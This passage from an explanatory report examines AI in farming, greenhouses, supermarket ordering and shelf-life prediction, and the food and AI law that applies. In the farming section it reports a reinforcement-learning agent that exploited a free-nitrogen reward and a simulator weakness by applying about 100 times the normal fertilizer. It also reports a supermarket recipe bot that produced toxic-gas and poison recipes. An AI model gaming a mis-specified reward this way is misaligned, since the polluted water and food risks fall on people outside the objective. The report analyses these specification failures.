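| Profit, nitrogen at double the price | 160 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Profit, nitrogen free | 19,920 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| Profit with a leaching penalty | 200 | 39 | 10,926 |

When nitrogen was free, the agent applied nearly 20 tonnes per hectare, about 100 times as much as the ordinary profit policy, and harvested 13 kilograms more maize. Its reward included no penalty for the extra 19,720 kilograms of nitrogen. Tao and colleagues intended this as an extreme case and did not propose it for farms. The result also depended on a weakness in the simulator, where the crop tolerated a dose that would probably kill real maize.

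More surprisingly, the leaching penalty made no useful difference. Each kilogram of leached nitrogen lowered the reward as much as 25 kilograms of maize raised it, yet the policy trained with the penalty leached slightly more than the one trained on profit alone. It also scored slightly lower on the reward that included the penalty, 1,651 points to 1,673, so training had not found the best policy for that reward. Tao and colleagues evaluated only one policy for each reward, and another training run might have reversed the order. Both policies leached far less than following the growers' guide did, so including the cost of fertilizer and water in the reward had already removed most of the waste.

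A leaching penalty is also hard to use outside a simulator because, as Tao and colleagues note, farmers can't readily measure leaching. They therefore trained a second agent to copy the first one's decisions using only weather, soil moisture and other available data, and it earned almost the same profit. But a farmer following the copied policy can't tell if the simulator underestimates leaching on their soil.

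### Newer rewards

Later studies have tried to make the reward or the policy more sensitive to pollution. In *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (2024), the learned policy used less nitrogen than a high-yield expert schedule, mainly by avoiding fertilizing on rainy days. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions* reports that agents reduced emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, without losing yield, though a lack of field data limits the emissions model. *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency* (2025) rewards efficient use of nitrogen. Its policy was nearly optimal but performed less well on soils with a different texture, which matters for pollution because water drains through sand much faster than through clay.

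Other rewards focus on the crop. *NDRL* (2025), a study of cotton, rewards yield and subtracts penalties when the plants are short of water or nitrogen. These penalties apply only to shortages, so something else has to discourage overuse of water and nitrogen.

*AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the widest test so far, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three crop simulators. The model reads the field's condition, the available actions and the objective as text. After training on yield alone, it was told to pursue profit, save water or manage nutrients carefully, and it did better on all three than the untrained model. A farm could therefore change the objective without retraining the model.

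Someone still has to write the right objective, and none of AgriManager's four objectives includes leaching. The closest one penalizes applying too much fertilizer and ending the season with soil nutrients outside a target range. The end-of-season check could miss nitrogen that rain has already washed out of the soil.

The model also needed the right data. It scored between 4.4 and 5.4 on most versions of one test, on a scale where 0 means doing nothing and 1 matches a set of standard farming rules. When Gui and colleagues removed the readings that indicate whether the crop needs an input, the score fell to 0.94. An agent is unlikely to obtain pollution data on its own if the data cost money. In *To Measure or Not* (2025), the agent has to pay to measure the crop and soil, and its reward is wheat yield minus costs. This gives it a reason to pay for a soil test that improves the harvest, but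 not for a groundwater test.

### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

Greenhouses are easier to automate than fields because software can control the heating, lighting, ventilation and carbon dioxide. AI systems have grown real crops in greenhouses during public trials. Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands organizes one of these, the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which teams run their algorithms in the university's greenhouses.

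The second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge based 50% of a team's score on net profit, 20% on sustainability and 30% on its AI strategy, according to Wageningen University & Research. HortiDaily's *Team Automatoes wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that every AI team made more profit than the human growers who served as a reference, and that the growers used the most resources. The winners made €6.86 per square meter. The growers must have made €3.10, the lowest of the six published profits.

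Three of the AI teams made between €3.19 and €3.59, only slightly more than the growers. With one crop per team, leads of that size could come from luck. The top two teams' lead is much more convincing, because they made about twice as much as the growers.

The winner of the fourth edition also made the highest profit, this time from dwarf tomatoes, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025). The winning team planted 40 pots per square meter, more than any other team, which HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* calls an "all-or-nothing strategy".

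None of the three scoring categories in the contest's second edition specifically covered food safety, such as pesticide residues or bacteria on the fruit. The tomatoes may still have been safe, and a well-run greenhouse may need less pesticide than an open field. But crowded plants dry more slowly, which favors fungal disease, and a grower may respond by spraying. A contest that measured residues would show whether the most profitable strategies leave more pesticide on the fruit.

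Simulated greenhouses have a similar gap. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for tomato revenue minus the cost of energy and carbon dioxide, with a penalty when the climate leaves its permitted range. Their model does not include crop disease, so the climate limits have to stand in for it. The agent can still break a limit whenever the extra profit exceeds the penalty. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) instead maximizes profit subject to a cap on total climate violations. A cap would also work for fertilizer, without anyone having to put a price on polluted water. In the hypothetical maize field, a cap of 30 kilograms of leaching makes 150 kilograms the best dose.

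Even a sensible total reward may not show how an agent earned it. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (Bie, Xu and Wang, 2026) splits the reward into seven parts, including temperature, humidity, light and the use of screens, and calculates the same parts from the challenge's records. A grower can then check whether a higher score came from better growing conditions or from a shortcut. None of the seven parts measures a food hazard, though humidity is relevant to mould.

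### Forty years of breeding for milk

Farming's best-documented case of maximizing the wrong score did not involve AI. Dairy breeders choose bulls by statistical selection. They estimate each bull's genetic merit from records of his relatives, especially his daughters, and combine the estimates into a selection index:

*I* = *b*₁ × milk + *b*₂ × fertility + …

The weights *b* work like the weights in an agent's reward. Suppose one bull's daughters give 800 kilograms more milk than average but have a pregnancy rate two points lower, while another's give 600 kilograms more and have an average pregnancy rate. If milk is worth $0.10 a kilogram and pregnancy rate has no weight, the first bull scores 80 and the second 60. If each point of pregnancy rate is worth $20, the first bull's score falls to 40 and the second ranks higher.

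Early breeding indices in most dairy countries focused on milk, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*. Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of US Holstein cows rose 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. But *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that the 2004 cows took about 30 days longer to conceive.

From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept an unselected dairy herd alongside one that it bred for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected herd, while the selected herd followed the national trend of rising yield and falling fertility. Better feed or busier farms could have caused the national changes, but the two herds lived under the same conditions, so the comparison is unusually strong evidence that selection itself reduced fertility.

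The genetic link between pregnancy rate and protein yield in dairy cows is fairly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a 2014 estimate of −0.18 for the genetic correlation, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. Genes also explain only about 4% of the variation in pregnancy rate between cows. A breeder comparing a few animals would hardly notice the trade-off, but its effects added up over 40 years of selection in the same direction.

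Poor records made the fertility problem harder to correct. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits* reports that some farms recorded only a cow's last insemination. A cow that needed four inseminations would then look as fertile as one that conceived on the first.

Breeders did correct the fertility problem. The United States introduced a national genetic evaluation of pregnancy rate in 2003, according to *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes*, and fertility became part of the main economic index. The genetic merit of US cows for fertility has since improved, which *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* attributes partly to the new index and DNA testing. Actual pregnancy rates rose even faster than genetic merit, which *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency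 in Dairy Herds* attributes partly to better herd management, including timed insemination.

Scandinavian breeders had selected for fertility and health traits, notably resistance to udder infections, for decades. Fertility in Norwegian Red cattle stayed fairly steady between 1985 and 2005 while it declined globally. Norway's farms differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Minnesota experiment, but it suggests that breeders elsewhere could have avoided much of the decline.

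The dairy case shows both a specification failure and a repair. Farmers who bought the semen lost money on infertile cows, so they had a strong reason to demand a better index. A similar repair may be harder for pollution, because nitrate in groundwater mostly harms people other than the farmers.

### Food hazards that yield could make worse

Maximizing yield or profit could affect at least four food hazards:

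- **Nitrate.** Extra fertilizer can raise nitrate in drinking water and in leafy vegetables. High levels in water are dangerous for babies because they reduce the blood's ability to carry oxygen.
- **Mycotoxins.** These are the toxins that moulds produce. Drought makes some of them more likely in maize, so an agent that saves water at the wrong time could increase the risk with little loss of yield.
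- **Pesticide residues.** An agent rewarded for undamaged crops would tend to spray more often or closer to harvest, unless its reward or its permitted actions prevented that.
- **Drug resistance.** An agent that manages livestock for fast growth could favor routine antibiotics, which help resistant bacteria spread.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system making any of these hazards worse on a real farm. In simulations, the free-fertilizer agent greatly increased nitrate leaching, while several others reduced it. The concern about the other three hazards is based only on argument.

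The lack of documented harm is only mildly reassuring, because few of these experiments could have detected it. Tao and colleagues list 28 variables that their simulator gives the agent. Two describe nitrogen lost to water or air each day, and three more give totals for the season, but none describes mould, pesticides or bacteria. A policy could raise the risk of mycotoxins in every simulated season without changing its score. On a real farm, tests after harvest might detect the contamination if they covered the right toxin.

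An agent's list of actions may also omit some of the best ways to protect water. Tahir and Mulla (2026), in *Linking remote sensing with crop modeling for yield and nitrate leaching predictions*, modeled ways to reduce leaching on 13,375 hectares of sandy farmland in Minnesota. Besides using less fertilizer, their scenarios included growing rye between maize crops and switching half the land under continuous maize to a rotation with alfalfa. An agent that controls only fertilizer and water could not choose either of these options, however heavily its reward penalized leaching.

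## Supermarkets: forecasting demand, cutting waste and setting shelf life

Supermarkets use software to decide how much fresh food to order, and judge it mainly by sales, empty shelves and waste. *Enterprise AI Canvas* (2020), a guide to planning AI projects, uses a fictional supermarket chain as its example and names the waste rate as a main measure of success. Shops can easily count what they sell and throw away, but they rarely learn whether the food made anyone ill, because customers eat it at home.

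### From forecast to markdown

In many shops, department managers still order fresh food by looking at last week's sales and relying on experience. Wolf, Harwood and Walkins (2026), in *The Food Operating System*, a report for the US food-waste nonprofit ReFED, explain that managers tend to order too much because employers often judge them on keeping shelves full. Automated ordering works in three steps:

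1. A model forecasts how much of each product customers will want, using past sales, the season, the weather and other data. One company, Guac, uses hundreds of local factors, such as school calendars and sporting events, and can forecast demand every 30 minutes.
2. The software compares the forecast with the stock on hand and recommends an order. Some shops let it place routine orders by itself.
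3. As products approach their expiry dates, the software picks out those that are unlikely to sell and suggests price cuts, known as markdowns. The British chain Iceland Foods is adopting a system for this, according to Sillitoe (2026), in *'Important priority': Iceland Foods brings AI decision intelligence to food waste reduction*.

The University of Florida's *Simple display changes in grocery stores could cut food waste* reports researchers' estimate that better display and pricing of older products could cut waste by more than 20% and raise profits by 6%. The savings come from selling food closer to the end of its shelf life, which is safe only if the date on the packet is right.

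### Why the usual order covers two days in three

The standard rule for the second step balances the cost of ordering too little against the cost of ordering too much. Suppose a missed sale costs a shop $2 and an unsold sandwich costs $1. Let *F* be the probability that the current order is enough to meet the day's demand. Adding one more sandwich saves $2 if demand is higher than the order and wastes $1 if it isn't, so it is worth adding as long as

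2 × (1 − *F*) > 1 × *F*

This holds until *F* reaches 2/3, so the shop should stock enough to meet all demand on two days out of three. In general, if a missed sale costs *m* and an unsold item costs *u*, the best probability of meeting all demand is *m* / (*m* + *u*).

If demand averages 100 sandwiches a day and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the rule gives an order of about 109. On average, the shop throws away 13 sandwiches a day and misses about four sales. If a better forecast halves the standard deviation, the order falls to 104, and both waste and missed sales halve. The main attraction of better forecasting is that a shop can waste less food without disappointing more customers.

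The rule doesn't account for safety. A sandwich contaminated with Listeria counts as a success if someone buys it and as a $1 loss if the shop throws it away. The rule also favors a longer shelf life. If the shop can sell leftovers the next day, an unsold sandwich might cost only 50 cents. The target probability then rises to 2 / 2.5, or 80%, the order rises to about 117, and some customers get older sandwiches.

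An ordering rule may not need a safety term, because the use-by date can stop sales before the food becomes dangerous. This works as long as someone has validated the date and the shop keeps the food at or below the temperature used to set it.

### Results from retailers

One of the largest published trials covers more than 1,300 US stores that used ordering software from Afresh or Shelf Engine between 2020 and 2022. Pacific Coast Collaborative's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Food Waste in Grocery Retail* (2022), a case study for an alliance of West Coast governments, reports that food waste fell by an average of 14.8% per store. In the stores using Shelf Engine, sales rose by 3% to 63%, depending on the product. There were no sales data for the Afresh stores.

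Those results are encouraging but not independent, because both software companies helped develop the case study. The case study also doesn't describe any comparison stores, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes during the pandemic. Wolf and colleagues warn that much of the evidence on AI and food waste comes from vendors.

After a cyberattack in spring 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer disconnected some of its systems, and staff took over forecasting and ordering by hand. Its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) show that food sales still rose by 7.8%, but the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, a drop worth roughly £140 million on food sales of about £4.5 billion. The company blamed the drop largely on markdowns and waste caused by allocating stock by hand, and said both fell once the systems were back.

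This comparison probably makes the software look better than it is. Staff were improvising in a crisis, and the company accepted more waste to keep shelves full. It also faced new taxes in the same period. The results don't describe the ordering system as AI, although Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) list waste reduction among the company's current uses of AI.

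Other retailers have published less. Tech Brew's *How one grocery chain used AI to reduce produce shrink* (2022) reports that a chain using Afresh lost 18% less produce. The South African retailer Pick n Pay is introducing a system that includes demand forecasting in more than 720 stores. ITWeb's *Pick n Pay targets faster online orders with AI* (2026) reports that staff in the pilot picked online orders about 30% faster.

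Neither the West Coast case study nor Marks & Spencer's accounts report a safety outcome, such as illness, contamination or the temperature of food when it was sold. *ORPR* (2025) also reports none for a better-designed test at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, though this is less surprising because JD.com sells much more than food. For 30 days in September 2025, a new model placed orders for some products while the existing algorithm handled the rest. The paper compares the two on storage costs, how quickly stock sold and how often products were available.

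Automated ordering may still make food safer. Afresh's chief executive told Wolf and colleagues that shops have "much leaner back rooms" after adopting its software. Bacteria have less time to grow when food spends less time in storage, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Smaller back-room stocks also leave stores with less food in reserve if demand jumps or a delivery fails. Wolf and colleagues note that a snowstorm or a competitor's promotion can make even the best forecast wrong. But Pacific Coast Collaborative reports that the pilot stores kept up with the pandemic's swings in demand better than they could have with staff estimates. Marks & Spencer's experience shows the drawbacks of depending on the software, but the company kept food on its shelves. None of these sources documents a shop running out because software had kept its stocks too low.

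### Demand that never reaches the till

Forecasts based on sales records can also underestimate demand. When a shelf is empty, the till records no sales, even if twenty customers wanted the product. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales, was built to address this problem.

Suppose customers want 80, 100 and 120 punnets of strawberries on three successive days, and the shop stocks 90 each day. It sells 80, 90 and 90, an average of 87, although average demand is 100. If the software then orders 87 a day and demand follows the same pattern, average sales fall to 85. If it then orders 85, they fall to 83. Orders drift down toward 80, and the forecast looks more accurate each time because the low orders keep sales close to it.

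This is another feedback loop, but retailers can correct it because they can find out when a shelf was empty. FreshRetailNet-50K marks those periods so that a model can estimate the missing demand. Shops have no similar record of which products were contaminated when they sold them. Standard laboratory tests for Listeria can take six days or more (Cipriani, Dalzini and colleagues, 2025, *Growth Rate Determination of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-To-Eat Fish Products*). Customers may have eaten a product with a five-day shelf life before the result arrives.

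### Listeria and a few degrees

A use-by date is a prediction that assumes a storage temperature. That assumption matters because Listeria can grow in a refrigerator, and food can contain a lot of it while still looking and smelling fresh. Infections are rare but can cause meningitis or blood poisoning, especially in older people and those with weak immune systems. In 2023, deli meats caused an outbreak in a German hospital. *Outbreak of listeriosis associated with consumption of deli meats in a hospital* explains that manufacturers cook such meats to more than 72 °C, but that Listeria can get in during later slicing or packing.

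Cipriani and colleagues added Listeria to packs of cubed salmon, kept them at 10 °C and measured how fast it grew. They then used a standard formula to estimate growth at lower temperatures:

*V*(*T*) = *V*(10) × (*T* + 2)² / 12²

Here *V* is the growth rate and *T* the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 10 °C the rate was 0.039 log units per hour, so the bacteria took about 26 hours to grow by one log unit, a tenfold increase.

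The salmon had a shelf life of five days at 0–2 °C. The table shows how much Listeria each gram would contain after five days at higher temperatures, calculated from the published rates. The EU limit is 100 per gram.

| Temperature | Growth rate (log units per hour) | After five days, starting from 1 per gram | After five days, starting from 10 per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 0.010 | 16 | 160 |
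| 7 °C | 0.022 | 440 | 4,400 |
| 10 °C | 0.039 | 48,000 | 480,000 |

Salmon that starts with one Listeria cell per gram stays within the limit at 4 °C, but at 7 °C it ends up with nearly 30 times as much Listeria, more than four times the limit. About one in 20 temperature readings at manufacturers and shops is 7 °C or higher, and the EU's reference laboratory for Listeria recommends using 10 °C to simulate home refrigerators.

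The table shows results from a fairly severe test, because the researchers chose a fast-growing strain. The largest figure may also be too high, since growth in two of the three batches leveled off at 20,000 to 50,000 per gram. But experiments at lower temperatures show the same pattern. In *Growth Potential of Listeria monocytogenes in Three Different Salmon Products*, Listeria in sushi salmon increased tenfold in three days at 5 °C and fiftyfold at 8 °C.

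Growth rates also depend on the food and its packaging. The European Food Safety Authority's risk assessment, *Listeria monocytogenes contamination of ready‐to‐eat foods and the risk for human health*, uses separate growth estimates for 13 combinations of food and packaging. Software that applied one rate to all chilled food would overestimate how long some products stay safe and underestimate it for others.

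### Pressure to extend the date

Retailers have a strong reason to want later dates on food. Pacific Coast Collaborative attributes 49% of the surplus food in US grocery stores in 2019 to concerns about date labels. Some of that food was probably still safe, so better evidence could justify extending some dates. But retailers risk selling unsafe food if they extend dates to cut the cost of waste without checking which microbes grow in the extra days.

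Facing a similar choice over energy costs, fruit processors and retailers in Sweden wanted to know if they could store cut fruit at 8 °C instead of 4 °C and sell it for eight days instead of four. Alsanius, Windstam and Mulaosmanovic (2025), in *Chill or Thrill*, tested this by adding Listeria to packs of apple, grape, melon and pineapple. At 4 °C, the Listeria did not grow during the first four days and had at most roughly tripled by day eight. At 8 °C, it increased about 23-fold in eight days. A compromise of one day at 4 °C and seven at 8 °C still led to a 17-fold increase.

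The researchers advised against the change without further safeguards. They had tested only one strain and one fruit mix, and Listeria is rare in cut fruit, with a Canadian survey finding it in about 0.5% of samples. But the case shows how validation should work, because the industry asked for evidence before relying on the new temperature. A cost-cutting algorithm that controlled the refrigerators would have immediate data on energy savings but none on Listeria.

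Software can also estimate shelf life without laboratory tests. Wolf and colleagues describe a system from the company Crisp that uses delivery, sales and stock records to calculate how long products lasted on the shelf in the past. It can show, for example, that products delivered on certain days of the week tend to go off sooner. This is useful for deciding how much to order, and Crisp presents it for that purpose.

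The same estimate would be a poor basis for a use-by date. Stock records show when staff threw food away or customers bought it, and neither depends on invisible bacteria. If every pack of salmon sold on its last day, a later date would look acceptable from the records. This misuse is possible, but there is no documented case of a retailer doing it. Stricter EU rules since July 2026 require ready-to-eat food in which Listeria can grow to have none in a 25-gram sample throughout its shelf life, unless the business can show that the level will stay within 100 per gram.

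### When the sensor measures the air

A fixed shelf-life date stays the same even if a pack spends an afternoon in a truck with broken cooling. Some newer systems instead use sensor data to predict the remaining life of each batch. According to Wolf and colleagues, these systems can account for how long a cooling failure lasted and recommend that a shop sell the batch quickly, send it somewhere closer or mark it down.

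For a bacterial hazard, such a model can add up the growth hour by hour:

log *N* = log *N*₀ + *V*(*T*₁) + *V*(*T*₂) + …

*N*₀ is the amount of Listeria at the start, *N* is the amount now, and *T*₁, *T*₂, … are the temperatures in each hour. The remaining life is the time until *N* reaches the limit if the food stays at its planned temperature. By Cipriani and colleagues' formula, Listeria in salmon grows four times as fast at 10 °C as at 4 °C, so a breakdown that keeps the salmon at 10 °C for 12 hours uses up two days of its life at 4 °C.

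The shelf-life calculation requires the temperature of the food, but a sensor on the wall of a truck measures the air. Suppose workers load salmon at 10 °C into a truck whose air stays at 4 °C, and the temperature difference halves every eight hours. As the salmon cools, its extra warmth causes additional Listeria growth equal to 29 hours of growth at 4 °C. A model that uses the sensor's readings therefore overestimates the remaining shelf life by more than a day.

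The opposite error happens when someone opens the truck's doors. The air warms quickly but the food hardly does, and the model may recommend marking down or discarding good salmon. Retailers are more likely to notice and correct this error because it costs them money. When the model overestimates the remaining life, the salmon sells as usual and the waste figures look better.

These examples are hypothetical, and no source documents an illness caused by this kind of sensor error, but the underlying risk is well established. *Modeling the Growth of Listeria monocytogenes Isolates in Low‐Temperature Environments* warns that uneven cooling or changes in temperature can let Listeria multiply in the cold chain, the series of refrigerated trucks, warehouses and shops that food passes through. Placing some probes between or inside packs would show how far the food's temperature differs from the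 air's.

Better temperature data would still leave *N*₀ unknown. In the table above, salmon that starts with ten Listeria cells per gram exceeds the limit even at 4 °C, while uncontaminated salmon stays free of Listeria at any temperature. Some systems also measure ethylene, a gas that ripening fruit gives off, but ethylene indicates ripeness, not contamination. The data also usually end at the checkout, and the customer's refrigerator may be much warmer.

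### A recipe bot for leftovers

The most widely reported AI failure at a supermarket involved the Savey Meal-bot, a recipe generator that the New Zealand chain Pak'nSave launched in mid-2023 to help customers save money and waste less food. Customers entered the ingredients they had at home, and the bot generated a recipe using only those, according to Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023).

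Some users entered things that weren't food. NZ Herald reports that the political commentator Liam Hehir listed water and two household chemicals and got a recipe for a drink that would have given off a toxic gas. Another user got instructions for a sandwich containing ant poison. As designed, the bot combined whatever people entered into something that looked like a recipe. Its designers had evidently assumed that people would enter only food, and the software didn't check.

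Pak'nSave told SBS that "a small minority" had used the tool inappropriately, and promised to keep improving its controls. Although these users were testing the bot's limits and few people would drink what it described, a company that releases a public tool should expect strange input, including from children or people who don't know that two cleaning products react.

When TRT World later entered fabric conditioner along with some food, the bot rejected the list because of "invalid ingredients". TRT World inferred that the company had updated the bot after the publicity. The site also carried a warning that nobody had reviewed the recipes and that customers must use their own judgment.

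Blocking household chemicals deals with the failure that made the news. A more ordinary risk is that a customer enters "cooked chicken" without mentioning that it has been in the refrigerator for nine days. Every ingredient on the list is valid, and the bot can't tell from the name whether the chicken is safe. It could ask how long and at what temperature the customer stored the leftovers, and recommend throwing some away, though that would conflict with its goal of reducing waste.

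## What food law and AI law require

In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, a company that sells food has to sell safe food, whether a person, a laboratory or an algorithm checked it. The company can't pass on that responsibility simply by warning customers to rely on their own judgment, as Pak'nSave warned users of its recipe bot.

A hypothetical factory fills jars with pasta sauce and uses a camera with a machine learning model to inspect every jar for glass fragments. The filling machine chips some jars, the camera passes the batch, and several customers cut their mouths. The main legal questions are who is liable, whether the factory had to validate the camera, and whether it had to tell anyone it was using AI.

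### Who is liable for a missed hazard

Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, states, "Food shall not be placed on the market if it is unsafe." Under Regulation 852/2004 on food hygiene, which has applied since 2006, "primary responsibility for food safety rests with the food business operator". Neither regulation has an exception for a business whose equipment failed.

Once glass is found in one jar, EU law presumes that the whole batch is unsafe unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the other jars are unsafe. The factory could hardly base that assessment on the camera that missed the glass, so it would need to use another method, such as X-rays, or recall the whole batch. Each EU country sets its own penalties, so whether a careful company is fined depends on the country.

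Great Britain kept these regulations after Brexit as "assimilated" law, while Northern Ireland still follows the EU versions. Companies in the UK have a defense under section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990 if they can prove that they "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence". The sauce factory would have a reasonable case if it had tested the camera on its own jars, kept it clean and stopped the line after the breakage, but a poor one if it had relied on the vendor's brochure.

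Under Section 21, the company can blame the vendor, but it normally has to notify the prosecutor before the hearing and identify the other person at fault. Software isn't a person, so the company would have to name the vendor or someone who worked on the system. The camera's archive could also weaken the defense, because a stored image with the glass plainly visible would show that a better check could have caught the glass.

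American law is stricter in one respect. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits the sale of adulterated food, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent for a misdemeanor. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. Executives can argue in their defense that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Delegating sanitation checks to a camera would probably not establish that defense, though no court seems to have decided such a case. Prosecutions like Park's are rare.

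Injured customers can also sue. Most US states hold sellers of defective food strictly liable, so the customer doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU and the UK have similar rules for producers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order a company to hand over evidence, which could include the camera's test results.

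A customer in the EU could therefore try to sue the camera's maker as well as the factory, but would have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. A camera that misses one fragment in a thousand isn't necessarily defective. The factory can't use the directive to recover the cost of the lost sauce, because the directive excludes property used only for business. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may cap the vendor's liability.

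### Whether a business has to validate its AI

Whether food law requires the factory to validate the camera depends mostly on what the factory's safety plan uses the camera for. If the plan relies on it to control glass, the factory needs evidence that it works. If the factory bought the camera to reject jars with crooked labels, food law doesn't require any validation, even if staff have gradually stopped looking for glass because they assume the camera does it.

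The American rule is the most explicit. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, most food factories must identify hazards and set up preventive controls, a system close to HACCP. Section 117.160 of the federal regulations requires them to validate that these controls are "adequate to control the hazard". They must do this before they start using the safety plan or, if they need to see the control working in production, generally within 90 days of starting to make the food. They must validate again if a change to the control could affect whether it works. A vendor that retrains the glass detector and installs the new version overnight could trigger that requirement without the factory noticing.

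The same section exempts sanitation controls and supplier programs from validation. A camera that judges whether a conveyor belt is clean, or a model that scores suppliers, may therefore not need to be validated. The supplier exemption matters because such a model could have cleared the leaded cinnamon in the applesauce case. The factory still has to verify that its sanitation and supplier programs are working, such as by swabbing equipment or reviewing suppliers' test results.

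In the EU, Article 5 of Regulation 852/2004 requires a permanent procedure based on HACCP, regular checks that its measures are "working effectively", and a review after any change to the product or process. The Commission's 2022 guidance on HACCP uses the word "validation", though the article itself doesn't. Great Britain has the same article. Neither the American nor the European rules set an accuracy threshold, so the factory has to justify missing, say, one fragment in twenty, and it is up to an inspector to object.

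An amendment to the EU's meat inspection rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* (2019), is about to give slaughterhouses a more specific rule on AI. An early text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627*, would let authorities use data from AI to "supplement or support" inspections before and after slaughter. The business would first have to validate the technology "to the satisfaction of the competent authorities". The country would also have to report the validation results to the Commission and the other member states before routine use.

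A committee of member states has approved the amendment, and the text appeared in the EU's register on 13 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Tilrettelegging for inspeksjoner i slakterier med lav kapasitet og viltbearbeidingsanlegg* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law. The Commission had not adopted it by then, and the final wording may differ from the early draft.

Reporting results to other governments is a safeguard, since a veterinarian in one country can question a weak study from another. But the draft puts the slaughterhouse in charge of validating a system that could save it money, and doesn't specify what to compare the camera with. A company could meet the requirement by showing that its camera agrees with inspectors, who missed most contaminated carcasses in the Danish trial. The draft does keep the existing Salmonella sampling.

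In Landbrug & Fødevarer's *Høringssvar om ændring af Kommissionens delegerede forordning (EU) 2019/624* (2026), Denmark's agriculture and food industry body welcomed the draft amendment, which it read as allowing AI as a support tool in slaughterhouses of any size. It proposed going further and allowing remote inspections, in which plant staff film the animals and carcasses on a smartphone while an official veterinarian directs them by video. That would ease the shortage of inspectors, but the veterinarian would see only what a slaughterhouse employee filmed.

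Britain has no equivalent amendment. Sharon Hodgson, a health minister, told Parliament on 23 March 2026 that the inspection rules for abattoirs are prescriptive and that delivering inspections differently would need new legislation. She also said that moving away from EU rules could restrict British meat exports (Hodgson, 2026, *Food*). The Food Standards Agency has commissioned a review of abattoir technology. In May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to work toward a deal under which Great Britain would follow most EU food rules as they change, so the EU amendment could eventually apply there too.

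### Why the AI Act mostly leaves food out

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, good training data, human oversight and tested accuracy. These almost certainly don't apply to the sauce factory's camera, although they would suit it well.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, gives the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. Food inspection isn't among them. The border control category concerns people, so it doesn't cover choosing which imported shrimp to test.

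Some of the boundaries in Annex III are odd. EU law on the resilience of critical services treats large-scale food production as a critical sector, but the infrastructure entry in Annex III covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A camera that checks baby food is therefore not high-risk, although an AI safety component at a waterworks can be. The employment category covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so a camera that scores employees on whether they wash their hands could be high-risk even though one that checks the food for glass would not be.

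The product route is harder to rule out. It applies if the AI is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess that product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive, and no food law is on it. But the list does include machinery law, which covers a sorting machine with a camera inside.

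Whether the camera is a safety component of that machine is debatable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, includes any component that its provider intends to "prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The amendment's preamble excludes quality control unrelated to safety, such as checking labels, but looking for glass is clearly about safety. The European Commission's draft also counts false negatives as malfunctions. However, these laws are about the machine's safety, and the glass makes the sauce dangerous, not the machine.

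The argument probably fails at the next step anyway, because machinery law requires third-party assessment for only a short list of machines, and an ordinary food sorter isn't on it. The list does include machines with self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function, so a sorter with a camera that keeps learning on the line might be covered. Even then, most of the AI Act wouldn't apply directly, because the July amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

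One food system that could plausibly qualify as high-risk is an AI controller for a retort, the pressurized steam vessel in which canneries sterilize cans. Pressure equipment is still in the main part of Annex I, so the controller could qualify if it keeps the vessel from bursting and the vessel needs third-party assessment. It would fall under the Act because of the danger of an explosion in the factory, although it may also decide whether the cans get hot enough to kill the bacterium that causes botulism.

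The dates have moved too. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| AI Act provision | Applies from | Effect on food |
|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, amended 27 July 2026 | Covers factories and agencies that use AI |
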